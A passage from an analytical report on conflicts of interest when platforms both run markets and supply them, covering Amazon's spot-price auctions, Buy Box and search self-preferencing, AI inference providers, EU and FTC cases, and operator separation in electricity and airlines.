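A reserve price can be part of supply, but Amazon's two plausible reasons for setting one don't explain why it would change at random every few hours, within the same proportional range in Ireland and Singapore. The first is to avoid renting out machines for less than they cost to run, which is normal for a seller. Ian Massingham, an Amazon manager, described the spot market to DCD as a way of recovering the marginal cost of unused capacity. The second is to keep spot prices high enough that on-demand customers don't all switch.

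In *Internet Marketplaces*, a 2002 book quoted by Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, Christina Ramberg likens a hidden reserve price to the seller bidding in its own auction. The risk is greatest when the seller can change the reserve after receiving bids, and Amazon held its customers' standing bids for as long as they wanted machines. An operator trying to exploit those bids would have kept the reserve just below them. The formula inferred for Amazon's reserve did not depend on the bids, so the hidden reserve looks less like overcharging than like a misleading account of where the price came from.

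The misleading account still caused harm. Customers who bid inside the range lost machines that nobody else needed. Others studied price histories for signs of demand, which the prices did not reflect, and researchers used the same data to model customers' bids. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues suggest that the constant price changes may have helped Amazon by pushing customers to bid above the range and by hiding how little demand there was, though they had no evidence of what Amazon intended.

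### The end of bidding

In November 2017 Amazon stopped using bids to set spot prices. In *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017), AWS promised "low, predictable prices" that would follow long-term trends in supply and demand. *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*, a post by Chelupati and Pary on Amazon's blog, described prices that move over days and weeks. Customers could still name a maximum price, but this no longer affected what anyone paid.

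Irwin and colleagues think the auction had become too complicated and volatile for most customers. It also caused more interruptions than a fixed price would, since a customer could lose its machine to a higher bidder even when Amazon did not need it back. Many customers bid the on-demand price, so their bids revealed little about what a machine was worth to them. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) instead infers that Amazon ended the auction to increase its profits. The price data do not show which motive mattered more.

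Wolski and colleagues compared prices in the three months before and after the change for 862 combinations of machine type and location in the United States. Prices rose by an average of 37 to 61 percent, depending on the region, but the median change was between 3 and 30 percent.

A few extreme cases account for much of the gap. In one location, the price of a very large machine rose nearly 1,500 percent, from $1.54 to $24.15. In another, the price of the same machine fell 90 percent, from $243.79 to $24.11. The two changes average to an increase of almost 700 percent, although the total price of the two machines fell by four-fifths. The $1.54 is also misleading, because Wolski and colleagues had removed suspected hidden reserve prices of about $245 from the first location's price history, and customers could get the machine for $1.54 only briefly.

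Even without the most extreme 5 percent of cases, prices rose by between 11 and 50 percent, depending on the region. The increases were concentrated in machines with large storage and in "accelerated" machines, such as those with the graphics processors (GPUs) commonly used for AI.

| Type of machine | Average price change after bidding ended | Further change by spring 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | −4.7% | +7.5% |
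| Extra processing power | +4.3% | +3.4% |
| Extra memory | +15.5% | +2.5% |
| Extra storage | +65.6% | +11.5% |
| Accelerated | +64.1% | −7.4% |

Baughman and colleagues, using similar data, report that the average machine became 11.55 percent cheaper, though they later call this an increase. Their findings on volatility are clearer, with the typical standard deviation of a price falling from 88 percent of its average before the change to 8 percent afterwards. Prices also lasted about 85 times as long. In their simulations, the new system was generally cheaper for long jobs, but the old one was cheaper for jobs of under an hour because they could run during a brief drop in price.

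Under the old rule, customers could check Amazon's conduct by comparing every shutdown with the published price. Now Amazon can shut down a machine at any price, and it does not publish how it chooses which machines to shut down. A tool that Wolski's team had built for a group of American universities stopped working. It had calculated how much to bid for a 99 percent chance of keeping a machine for a day. Wolski told DCD that after the change he saw no sign of a market, only retail prices that Amazon controlled.

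Cast AI, which sells cloud cost-cutting software, reports in *Spot Instance Pricing* that from 2022 to 2023 average spot prices rose by 21 percent at Amazon and 108 percent at Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and fell by 26 percent at Google. Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances* cites a former Amazon employee who said that Amazon raised prices on its busiest types of machine to steer customers towards idle ones. A price based on supply and demand should rise when demand is high, although Rackspace, a competitor, criticizes Amazon for these increases.

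Similar questions arise about the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud. *Sharp behavioral changes in preemptible instance pricing* (Movsowitz Davidow, Agmon Ben-Yehuda and Dunkelman, 2022) analysed more than three years of its prices and found sharp changes that happened in many markets at the same time.

According to *Opportunistic Scheduling for Optimal Spot Instance Savings in the Cloud* (2026), spot prices are stable at Amazon and Azure, fixed for 30 days at a time at Google and set at a constant 50 percent discount at Oracle, so bidding strategies are irrelevant. Amazon still publishes 90 days of price history, and a spot machine now starts at no more than the on-demand price, according to AWS's *View Spot Instance pricing history*.

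Because price no longer shows how scarce machines are, researchers have begun to test availability directly. *Ding-Dong Ditch* (2026) sent Amazon and Azure test requests for ten machines at a time and compared the number that succeeded with the number of spot machines it could keep running. In trials between December 2024 and March 2026, the two numbers matched 77 percent of the time at Amazon and 89 percent at Azure. When they differed, the test nearly always underestimated what was available. Customers can use such tests to detect shortages, but not to check whether Amazon's prices follow long-term demand, because only Amazon knows how many machines it has and how many customers want them.

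### A resale market and a rival auction

Amazon also runs a market in which it does not set the prices. Customers can reserve a machine for one or three years at a discount, and those who no longer need it can sell the remaining months. Sellers set their own prices, the cheapest matching offer sells first, and Amazon takes 12 percent. Ambati, Irwin and Shenoy, in *No Reservations*, recorded the offers every half hour from September 2018 to May 2020, and think this is probably the only large competitive market for computing power.

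They found tens of thousands of listings and estimated sales at millions of dollars a month. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that every offer that disappeared had been sold. Prices varied far more than on the spot market. Some sellers charged less than Amazon did for a new reservation, and a few asked for more than the on-demand price. The market was also thin enough for one customer to roughly triple the capacity on offer in Amazon's Oregon region by listing 500 machines.

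Amazon still has the same kind of conflict of interest here as the retail site that sells its own kettle. It earns 12 when a customer resells a reservation for 100, but when it sells a new one at that price it keeps the full 100, less its costs. It could gain by making resale inconvenient, and it requires customers to hold a reservation for 30 days before listing it, though that rule also discourages speculation. Ambati and colleagues do not report that Amazon favours its own reservations. Buyers can at least see the competing offers, which spot customers never could.

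In 2024 the hosting company Rackspace launched a spot auction. Rackspace says that bids start at a tenth of a cent per hour, that customers see the current market price before bidding, and that they lose a machine only if the price rises above their bid. It presents this as the open auction that Amazon never ran, without hidden formulas or capacity manipulation.

Customers can check part of this, because anyone whose machine stops while the price is below their bid knows that Rackspace has broken its rule. But Rackspace is both operator and supplier, as Amazon was, and its shutdown rule is essentially Amazon's old one. If Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues are right, that rule did not stop Amazon from using a hidden reserve price. A Rackspace customer cannot tell from its own bid and the market price how many machines Rackspace has kept back, or whether every rival bid is real.

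### When the supplier also competes with its customers

A company that rents out computing power for AI may also sell AI products that run on the same machines. It can then favour its own products by giving them faster service, without changing any prices. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) models when this is profitable for a provider that sells inference (running a trained AI model to answer requests) to outside developers and also runs an app that competes with theirs.

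The provider chooses the price of access and the quality of service, such as speed, for itself and for each rival. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter. Consumers then choose among the apps according to quality and price. All rivals are alike, and better service costs the provider progressively more. The provider serves its own app better than its rivals' when

α · m · S · [(1 − S) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

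α is the share of an app's quality that depends on inference, m is the provider's profit margin on its app, S is that app's market share, and s is each rival's share. The left side measures what the provider's app gains when its own service improves and its rivals' service gets worse. The right side measures the access fees the provider loses when poor service drives rivals away, where p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, q is the quality of the rival's service, and η is the percentage by which entry falls when that quality drops by 1 percent.

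Suppose inference accounts for half of an app's quality, the provider's app has 40 percent of the market with a margin of 1.67, and each rival has 10 percent. The left side is then 0.23. If access costs 0.4, rivals enter with probability 0.8, their service has a quality of 0.8 and η is 0.5, the right side is 0.20. The left side is larger, so the provider favours itself. With costs that fit these numbers, the provider's own service has a quality of 0.96. A supplier that charged the same price but had no app of its own would give the developers a quality of about 0.90 instead of 0.80. If η were 1, the right side would be 0.40 and the provider would have no reason to discriminate.

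A higher access price also weakens the motive, because the provider loses more revenue when a rival leaves. So do ready alternatives, and Besanson acknowledges that software for switching between AI providers may make rivals quicker to leave. The model has only one provider, so it represents that competition only through η. It also assumes that rivals see the quality of service before they commit. In practice they may not notice a small slowdown, or may blame it on heavy traffic, which would make discrimination safer for the provider than the model implies.

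The model also does not include a fixed stock of chips. In a shortage, the provider's own app cannot use the chips that serve rivals, which could strengthen the provider's motive to discriminate. But a shortage could also raise the price of access, which would weaken that motive.

Besanson applies the model to four companies as of April 2026 and rates conditions at Google and OpenAI as the most favourable to discrimination. Anthropic's risk is low in consumer products and higher in coding tools, where Claude Code competes with products built on Anthropic's models. Microsoft has limited its ability to steer customers by offering several companies' models. These ratings rest partly on Besanson's judgement of the inputs. They compare incentives and are not evidence that any of the companies has degraded a rival's service.

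A public market price for inference would give developers something to compare their terms with. In *The Graded Kilobyte*, Sarantinos (2026) proposes a market price per kilobyte of compressed output, with a price index, forward contracts and eventually an exchange. An "expert" firm would grade each provider's quality by mixing test questions with known answers into ordinary traffic. The proposal comes from Veltisto, a company with an interest in such a market.

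The expert would also have a conflict of interest, because it would publish the grades and the index while buying inference from providers, reselling it at a markup and deciding which provider answers each request. Sarantinos would therefore bar it from accepting payment for grades or betting on its own index, and would require it to match every forward contract it sells with a purchase.

These rules do not change the markup. An expert that gives a cheap provider too high a grade can send it more traffic and keep a larger margin. Sarantinos expects customers to leave an expert that serves them badly, but the proposal assumes that customers often cannot judge the quality of an answer even after they receive it. It relies on customers to notice poor results over time, and on competing experts to check one another's grades.

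## Do retail platforms favour their own goods, and does it harm buyers?

A retail platform decides what shoppers see first, so it can favour its own goods without misstating a bid or inflating a bill. Most shoppers don't look much further. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded 3,019 real searches on Amazon and found that the shopper never went past the first page of results in 72 percent of them. Shoppers saw only about half of the products on a full page.

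Amazon also steers shoppers after they have settled on a product. When several merchants sell the same shoe in the same size, Amazon lists their offers on one page and picks one as the "featured offer", or Buy Box. The purchase buttons lead to that seller, and the other offers are behind a link further down. According to *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design*, this makes one seller easier to inspect and all the others harder.

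*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2024) cites industry estimates that the featured seller makes 80 to 90 percent of a product's sales. That share overstates how much being featured increases sales, because Amazon tends to feature offers that many shoppers would have picked anyway. *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search* (Lee and Musolff, 2023) estimates that 34 percent of shoppers consider only the featured offer, while the rest compare all the sellers.

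### An auction decided by a score

The contest for Amazon's featured offer resembles a reverse first-price auction, in which merchants compete by asking for less and the winner charges the price it asked. Amazon in effect scores each offer on price, delivery speed and the seller's ratings, among other things, so better service can make up for a higher price. Lee and Musolff estimate that raising a price by 1 percent still cuts an offer's chance of winning by about a fifth.

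Suppose a site sells a toaster at 21 and a merchant sells the same toaster there at 20, with equally good delivery and ratings. The site secretly subtracts 2 from its own price before its software compares the two offers. The site's offer therefore counts as 19 and wins, and the merchant has to charge less than 19 to replace it.

Whether the bonus harms shoppers depends on the merchant's costs. If the site takes a 15 percent commission, a merchant that buys the toaster for 15 can cut its price to 18.90, keep 16.07 after commission and still make a profit. Shoppers then pay 1.10 less than they would have without the bonus. But a merchant that buys the toaster for 16.50 would lose money at 18.90, so it stays at 20, and shoppers who take the default pay the site's price of 21. The site could raise that price to just under 22 and still keep the default position. As with the house kettle in the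 earlier example, the site has an incentive to make the sale itself because its margin is larger than its commission.

A merchant can see when it loses to a more expensive offer, but this is weak evidence of favouritism, because the cheapest offer won in only 42 percent of cases in Lee and Musolff's data. The site can point to faster dispatch, fewer complaints or easier returns, and the merchant cannot see how much each of these counts. Amazon lawyer Nate Sutton told Congress that the company applies "the same criteria" to merchants and to itself. If a site made that promise but secretly gave its own offers a bonus, merchants could not detect it. As with ad exchanges, a first-price rule does not stop the operator from picking the offer that earns it more.

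Amazon can also leave the position empty. This works like a secret reserve price, except that it is a maximum. Lee and Musolff find that once the cheapest offer exceeds the manufacturer's suggested price, each further 1 percent increase in that offer's price makes the position about half a percentage point more likely to be empty.

### Why a high rank proves little

A platform's own products often merit a high rank. Farronato and colleagues report that, in searches that returned any of Amazon's own brands, those brands cost $26 on average, compared with $38 for other products, and had more than twice as many customer ratings. Amazon's brands appeared in 33rd place on average, ten places above the rest, and their lower prices and larger number of ratings presumably account for some of that gap.

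One way to look for favouritism is to check whether house products rank above others with the same price, ratings, delivery time and other visible features. Anyone can run this test on public data, but a researcher may mistake merit that the data doesn't show for favouritism. If buyers return the house kettle half as often as a similar one, a site that cares about satisfied customers will rank it higher, and the researcher will see a bias. The test can also understate favouritism. A site that has promoted its own kettle for years will have collected more reviews for it, and a researcher who counts reviews as merit will miss part of the favouritism.

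The outcome-based test compares how well products sell from the same position. If merchants' kettles sell ten a day when listed third, and the site's own kettle sells seven a day there, the site has given its kettle a better place than its sales justify. The researcher does not need to know what makes a kettle good, because buyers' choices already reflect it. But the test needs sales figures, which platforms rarely publish, and a way to separate the effect of position from other influences on sales.

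Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) compare the two tests. They start by defining a ranking as biased if another ranking could have produced more total benefit for shoppers and sellers, with some chosen weight on each group. This definition does not mention ownership.

In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt (2026) proposes that ownership may affect an offer's rank only through an accurate prediction of how the offer would do in each position. A ranking bonus of 2 for the site's own toaster is legitimate if shoppers trust the site's returns policy so much that they buy that toaster at 21 as readily as a merchant's at 19, but it is self-preferencing if they see no difference between the two sellers. To tell these cases apart, a platform could assign the featured position at random among offers with equal predicted merit and watch what shoppers do. Haupt would apply the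 same definition to AI shopping agents, which might steer users towards merchants connected to their developers.

### What the search rankings show

In a 2023 study, Farronato and colleagues had 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States install a browser extension that recorded 228,281 results from their searches. Within the same search, Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products. After the researchers accounted for price, ratings, delivery, stock and relevance to the search, the gap was 3.8 places. Buying an advertisement moved a product up by 6.6 places. Familiarity does not seem to explain the gap, because well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers got no clear boost. But the researchers lacked Amazon's data on how often people clicked on or bought each product.

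*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, by Joel Waldfogel, finds a much larger gap of 24 places in more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites worldwide. The study accounts for only a few basic product features, so much of the gap probably reflects the products' merit rather than favouritism. More tellingly, the gap narrowed shortly after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that brings a ban on self-preferencing. Amazon's products are unlikely to have become less appealing just then. Amazon may have demoted them because it had been favouring them, or because it expected regulators to use a crude test that even a fair ranking would fail.

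Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost no favouritism in Amazon's search results. They used about a million daily observations from its German, French and British sites, and measured each product's visibility across all searches, giving more weight to popular searches and to positions that draw more clicks. For products that both Amazon and other merchants sold, they tested whether visibility rose when Amazon was the featured seller. It rose in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, by 4.9 percent. They also compared the Amazon Basics house brand with similar house brands of independent merchants, and found that Amazon's products were 46 to 50 percent less visible.

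Several differences could explain why this study and the American one disagree. Jürgensmeier and Skiera used anonymous searches, so they would miss favouritism in personalized results. They also counted a product's sales rank as merit, although past favouritism by Amazon would have raised a product's sales. They relied mainly on comparing similar products and used the outcome-based test only as a check. Their analysis of shared products took Amazon's choice of featured seller as given, so it would not detect favouritism in that choice if Amazon then ranked the product fairly.

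*When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash et al., 2021) examines a different channel, the "related items" that Amazon suggests on product pages. It treats the suggestions as a network of links from one product to another, and finds that the paid links favoured Amazon's own brands significantly more than the unpaid ones did. Because the unpaid links are the baseline, the comparison cannot detect a bias that both kinds share. It also doesn't show whether Amazon's brands simply advertise more, which they can do more cheaply than other merchants because what they pay for advertisements on Amazon stays within the company.

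### What the featured offer shows

The choice of featured offer is easier to study than search rank because all the sellers on a page offer the same product. Lee and Musolff used data from a company that adjusts prices automatically for merchants. The data covered 50,486 products from August 2018 to March 2020 and showed which offer Amazon featured after each price change. When Amazon was one of the sellers, it featured its own offer 65 percent of the time.

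Part of that success came from fast dispatch and Amazon's own warehouses, which merchants can also use for a fee. After accounting for dispatch, warehousing, price and customer feedback, Lee and Musolff still found an advantage for Amazon worth about 5 or 6 percent of the price, depending on the version of the estimate. That would be a little over 1 on the house toaster priced at 21.

They also estimated what shoppers themselves would pay for the same features, which makes it possible to check whether the bonus reflects shoppers' tastes.

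| Feature of the offer | Equivalent price cut in Amazon's choice | Equivalent price cut for shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch one day sooner | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Uses Amazon's warehouses | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Amazon is the seller | 4.6% | 29.3% |

If these figures are right, Amazon gives its own offers less weight than shoppers do. The advantage would then be acceptable under Haupt's definition, though not under a comparison of similar offers. However, the 29.3 percent figure is the least reliable in the table because Lee and Musolff had no data on Amazon's own sales. They inferred Amazon's appeal from how much less a merchant sold when Amazon was on the same page, so anything else that drew buyers to Amazon's offer would look like a preference for Amazon.

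Merchants who do their own shipping might object more to the middle row. Amazon earns fees from merchants who use its warehouses, so giving them extra weight also favours one of its own services. Amazon gives warehouse use slightly more weight than shoppers do, but the estimates are too imprecise to conclude much from the difference.

### When bias hurts buyers and when it helps them

Lee and Musolff calculate that Amazon's advantage leaves shoppers better off by about $9 per product per month, because it leads more of them to a seller they prefer. In their model, the advantage also has hardly any effect on how many merchants enter the market. But they assume that Amazon keeps its prices the same. Shoppers could lose if the advantage led Amazon to raise prices by more than 2 percent, which its 5 percent head start gives it room to do.

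de Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, study what a favoured seller does with its head start. In their model, shoppers rely on an intermediary that leans towards one of the sellers, and each seller decides how good a deal to offer. The result depends on whether the interests of sellers and shoppers are "congruent" or "conflicting".

The interests of sellers and buyers conflict when offering a better deal reduces the seller's profit on every sale, as a price cut does. A seller that the platform favours gets many customers anyway, and a price cut would reduce its profit on all of them. It therefore offers a worse deal than its rival, and the bias harms shoppers. For example, the price of the platform's own toaster can rise to just under 22.

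Interests are congruent when treating customers better also makes each one worth more to the seller. Suppose a site sells 2,000 of its own kettles a year, and a rival maker sells another 2,000 through it. A better design would cost 3,000, make each kettle worth 1 more to its buyer, and save the maker 1 per kettle in returns. Neither maker invests, because 2,000 in savings would not cover the cost. If the site steers 1,500 of its rival's customers to its own kettle, it sells 3,500, and the savings cover the cost of the new design. Buyers gain 3,500 in total, minus whatever the 1,500 lose by getting a kettle that suits them less well, so bias can leave buyers better off overall.

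The same ban on favouritism could therefore lower the price of the toaster and keep the better kettle from being made, and de Cornière and Taylor find that the effects of proposed remedies depend on which situation applies. The contest for the featured offer looks closer to the conflict case, because the sellers offer identical goods and compete largely on price. This makes Lee and Musolff's assumption about Amazon's prices hard to rely on beyond the short run.

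House brands are a more mixed case, since Amazon can change their quality as well as their price. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, ran a field experiment to test how much shoppers value these brands. In 2023 they recruited Americans to install a browser extension and complete a set of shopping tasks. The extension hid all of Amazon's brands from one group, random products from a second, and nothing from a third.

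People who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, star ratings and delivery times, but far fewer reviews. They did not search for longer or visit other shops more often. A model of shoppers' preferences based on these choices implies that removing Amazon's brands would reduce the benefit shoppers get from a search by 5.4 percent, or 17 cents. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices. Removing the same number of randomly chosen products would reduce the benefit by 3 percent.

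Shoppers can benefit from having Amazon's brands on the site and still lose from their placement, so the researchers also simulated a demotion. Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher than products with the same visible features, and still about five places too high after the researchers allowed for the hidden appeal their model inferred from people's choices. This is better evidence of favouritism than the 2023 study offered. Yet moving the brands down by five or six places made shoppers worse off by about 0.3 percent, because many people like these brands and would have to look further to find them. The loss is so small that it mainly suggests demotion would not help shoppers much, rather than that it would hurt them.

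The experiment was limited to frequent Amazon customers who shopped on a computer. The researchers could not directly measure shoppers' overall sensitivity to price, so they set it using an outside survey of sellers' profit margins. In the simulations, other sellers could change their prices but could not leave the site, join it or improve their products. Fradkin, one of the three authors, took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after completing the research.

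Whether merchants stay or leave may matter more in the long run than how a site ranks products today. A site that drives merchants away loses their commissions and offers shoppers less choice. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *When e-commerce platforms promote their own products* (2025) summarizes research by Long and Amaldoss, who conclude that self-preferencing is therefore not always good business. Shoppers seem less likely than merchants to deter it. When Jürgensmeier and Skiera surveyed 300 British online shoppers in 2024, 78 percent already suspected Amazon of favouring products it sold itself, and 74 percent said proof would not change how much they bought there.

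### The law on self-preferencing

In Europe's leading case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 over how its search results treated comparison-shopping services, which list prices from many shops. Google displayed its own service in a box at the top of the results. Its ranking software pushed rival services down to later pages but did not apply the same demotions to Google's service.

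The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine against Google in September 2024. The Commission had to show that the conduct went beyond normal competition in the circumstances of that market, where rivals depended on Google for visitors they could not easily get elsewhere. The court did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own services.

To comply with the 2017 decision, Google let rival services bid for places in the box and had its own service bid against them. Google said its service would operate as if it were a separate business. But when Google's service wins, one part of Google pays another, so the company as a whole gives up only what the highest-bidding rival would have paid.

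Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest platforms in the EU, says that a gatekeeper must not treat its own products "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar products of others. The Commission does not have to prove that shoppers were harmed, so a platform cannot defend itself with the finding that demoting its products would not help them. A merchant that loses a sale because the platform secretly ranks its own product higher is harmed even if the buyer is satisfied. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue.

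Whether Amazon breaches a rule against favouring its own offers over similar ones depends on what "similar" means. Its advantage as a featured seller looks like a breach if the word refers to visible features, but Lee and Musolff's estimates suggest the advantage is allowed if it refers to how well shoppers would respond to an offer. The definition matters less for house brands, because Farronato and colleagues find that they rank about five places higher in American search results than can be explained, even after allowing for appeal that visible features don't capture.

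Copenhagen Economics' *Playing Favourites?* (2026) cites Amazon's Buy Box commitments in Europe, alongside the Google Shopping fine, as evidence of regulators' growing concern about self-preferencing. In December 2022 the European Commission closed two investigations after Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, which appears in the Buy Box. Amazon also agreed to show a second offer if it differs enough from the first in price or delivery, and to stop using merchants' private sales data to benefit its own retail business. A shopper who sees the house toaster at 21 might now also see the merchant's at 20. The second offer limits the damage from a hidden bonus for house goods even if nobody detects the bonus, but only for shoppers who look at both offers.

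In the United States, the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023 under general antitrust law. They accused Amazon of biasing its search results towards its own products over ones it knew to be better, but the main dispute ahead of trial concerns pricing rules. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that, according to the FTC, Amazon's contracts until 2019 forbade merchants to sell more cheaply elsewhere. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price on another site.

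Such a rule can raise prices even if Amazon never favours its own goods. Suppose a merchant sells a toaster on Amazon for 20 and keeps 17 after a 15% commission. On its own website, where a sale costs it only 1, it charges 18 and also keeps 17. Amazon finds the lower price and removes the merchant from the featured position. The merchant could cut its Amazon price to 18, but would keep only 15.30. If most of its sales come through Amazon, it will probably raise the price on its own website to 20 instead. The FTC and the states say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

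Judge John Chun in Seattle will decide the case without a jury. On November 25, 2026, the two sides responded to each other's last major pretrial motions, which could narrow the claims and the expert evidence. Replies are due on December 23. The trial is set for March 29, 2027, but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the date is in dispute because a California judge has called the January start of a related trial unrealistic. Recent cases suggest that the FTC would struggle to get a break-up if it won and asked for one. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the FTC and the Justice Department have lost all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies.

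## Does it help to separate the operator from the supply?

If the conflict comes from one company being both operator and supplier, the obvious remedy is to remove one of those roles. Structural separation requires the operator and the supplier to be independently owned. Settlement separation is a weaker measure that sends buyers' payments to the supplier without passing through the operator's accounts.

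### An operator that earns only a fee

Lovén and colleagues work out when separation makes an operator honest. In the earlier example with two machines and bids of 10, 8 and 3, suppose the machines belong to someone else and the operator earns a fixed fee of 1 for each one it rents out. In an honest auction, the supplier receives 6 and the operator earns 2 in fees. If the operator invents a bid of 7.99, the supplier receives 15.98 but the operator still earns 2, so only the supplier gains from the cheating.

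Lovén and colleagues prove that such an operator cannot gain by any undetectable deviation if five conditions hold:

- Buyers' payments go straight to the supplier, for example through an escrow account. An operator that handled the money could bill a buyer 7.99, pass on 3 and keep the rest.
- The operator has no stake in the machines or in what they earn.
- It has no tie to any bidder. If it owned one, it could profit through that bidder instead, for example by showing it the rival bids.
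- Demand exceeds capacity. An honest auction then fills every machine, so the operator cannot collect more fees by changing the result.
- It earns no fee on units that nobody receives. Otherwise it might collect fees on machines assigned to invented customers.

The proof covers the multi-unit second-price rule with no reserve price to raise revenue. A reserve would give the operator a new incentive to cheat, because it now cares about volume and not price. If the supplier set a reserve of 9 in the example, an honest auction would leave one machine idle, and the operator could earn a second fee by selling that machine to the bidder at 8. The supplier would probably notice, since it would be paid less than its reserve.

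In simulations of 1,200 rounds, no form of cheating raised the operator's income while all five conditions held. Phantom bids and overcharges became profitable again when buyers' payments passed through the operator's accounts. The ban on fees for undelivered units made no difference in these simulations, because each customer wanted one unit and the market was full. A fee on a phantom customer's unit only replaced the fee on the real customer it pushed out.

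Stock exchanges already separate the operator from the supply, roughly speaking, since they match buyers with sellers for a fee without owning the shares. Separation has disadvantages for the operator, which can no longer earn interest on money passing through its hands or subsidize the market with profits from the data it collects there, and has to deal with an outside clearing firm.

The weakness of separation is that the operator loses nothing by cheating, even though it gains nothing either. The supplier gains 9.98 from the phantom bid of 7.99, so it could pay the operator 1 to enter the bid and both would profit. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that side payments bring the problem back. An operator that has to compete for suppliers' business may cheat without a bribe, since suppliers will tend to prefer the marketplace with higher prices. If a company such as Google or Amazon hired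 an independent auctioneer for its own ads or machines, the auctioneer would also have a reason to favor the supplier, because the company would be its only client and it would want to be hired again.

### Any stake at all brings the motive back

Suppose the operator also receives a share λ of everything buyers pay. Its income is then

φ × (units delivered) + λ × (total payments)

where φ is the fee per unit. An overcharge of ε leaves the number of units unchanged and adds λε to the operator's income. That is positive for every λ above zero, so the auction stops being credible at the smallest stake. With a stake of 10 percent, the operator keeps 10 percent of each overcharge, or 0.40 of the 3.99 in the very first example. The simulations gave the same result. The best phantom bid brought in up to 1.12 in a round, where no customer's task was worth more than 1, and an operator with a 10 percent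 stake kept 0.112 of it.

Lovén and colleagues conclude that every commercial marketplace fails this test because it takes a commission. That includes auction houses, eBay and an ad exchange that keeps 20 percent, even if they own nothing they sell.

This is correct, but the definition of a credible auction depends only on whether cheating is profitable, not on how profitable it is, so it treats an operator that could gain a cent like one that could gain a fortune. Although no single bidder can detect the breach, a former employee or a lawsuit may still expose it. Suppose exposure would cost the operator 40 for each overcharge of 3.99. An operator that keeps the whole overcharge is deterred only if the chance of exposure is above about 10 percent, while one with a 10 percent stake is deterred by a chance of about 1 percent. A smaller stake therefore doesn't make an operator trustworthy by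 itself, but it allows much weaker checks to deter overcharging.

Even a small incentive can be worth a lot of money in a large market. If phantom bids take 0.9 to 2.2 percent of the value of the service, as in the tight-capacity simulations, an operator with a 10 percent stake in a market that creates $10 billion of value a year gains $9 million to $22 million a year from them. That could pay for quite a few engineers to fine-tune a pricing formula.

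Separation also leaves in place a supplier's motive to hold back capacity.

### Electricity: first separate staff, then a separate operator

For much of the twentieth century, a typical American electric utility owned power plants, long-distance lines and the local network, and sold their services as a package. When other companies began to build plants, they needed the lines of the utilities they were competing with to reach customers.

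Suppose a utility owns the only line to a town that will pay up to 50 for a unit of power. The utility can generate that unit for 38, a rival can do it for 30, and the regulated charge for using the line is 5. If the line is open, the rival undercuts the utility by selling at just under 43, and the utility earns the charge of 5. If the utility reports that the line is full, it sells its own power at 50 and earns 12. The town pays 7 more, and the power costs 8 more to produce. The rival can't easily tell whether the line was full, because the utility calculates the available capacity.

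The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) addressed this conflict in April 1996 with Order 888, *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities*, which applied to about 166 utilities. Each had to publish terms for using its lines, take service for its own new wholesale trades on the same terms, and give rivals the same information about the lines at the same time as its own traders. Employees who sold power had to work apart from those who ran the lines, but the order did not require any utility to sell off assets or reorganize as a company. FERC expected the order to save $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year.

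Lawyers call this functional separation. Its effect is limited in the example because the 5 that the utility's sales staff now pay to use the line goes to their own employer. The company as a whole still earns 12 if it reports a full line and 5 if it doesn't.

Less than four years later, in *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), known as Order 2000, FERC reported that utilities might still be discriminating against their rivals, and that managing the lines utility by utility was also inefficient. It wanted utilities to hand control of their lines to regional organizations and put independence first among their required features. According to a summary by CAISO, California's grid operator, FERC proposed that the organization and its employees have no financial interest in any company that traded in the market, that no trader or group of traders control its decisions, and that it alone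 be able to propose changes to its terms of service.

The ban on financial interests makes the zero-stake condition a legal requirement. In the example, an operator that owns no plant earns nothing by hiding spare capacity on the line. FERC achieved this without a general break-up of utilities, because a utility could keep its plants and lines and hand over only the operation of the lines. Joining was voluntary, but utilities had to file either a plan to join or an explanation for not joining. Independent operators now run the grid for roughly two-thirds of American electricity demand, while integrated utilities still run their own grids in much of the Southeast and the West.

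An independent operator cannot by itself stop suppliers from driving up prices. California had an independent operator by 1998, and its big utilities had sold many of their power plants to other companies. In 2000 and 2001 wholesale prices soared, and there were rolling blackouts. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Electric Utility Regulation* (2001) recounts that the market's restructuring failed and that FERC, which had been reluctant to intervene, introduced measures against market power. Drought and a badly designed market were partly to blame, but plant owners could also raise the price by withholding power when supplies were short, and a neutral operator could only pass the high bids on. Grid operators therefore also have monitors who watch the sellers.

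### Airlines: a ban on bias, then a sale

In the late 1970s, American Airlines and United began installing computer terminals in travel agencies. American's system, Sabre, and United's, Apollo, listed flights from many airlines, and agents booked mostly from the first screen. Each owner put its own flights near the top. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that this advantage was the competitive reason for building the system.

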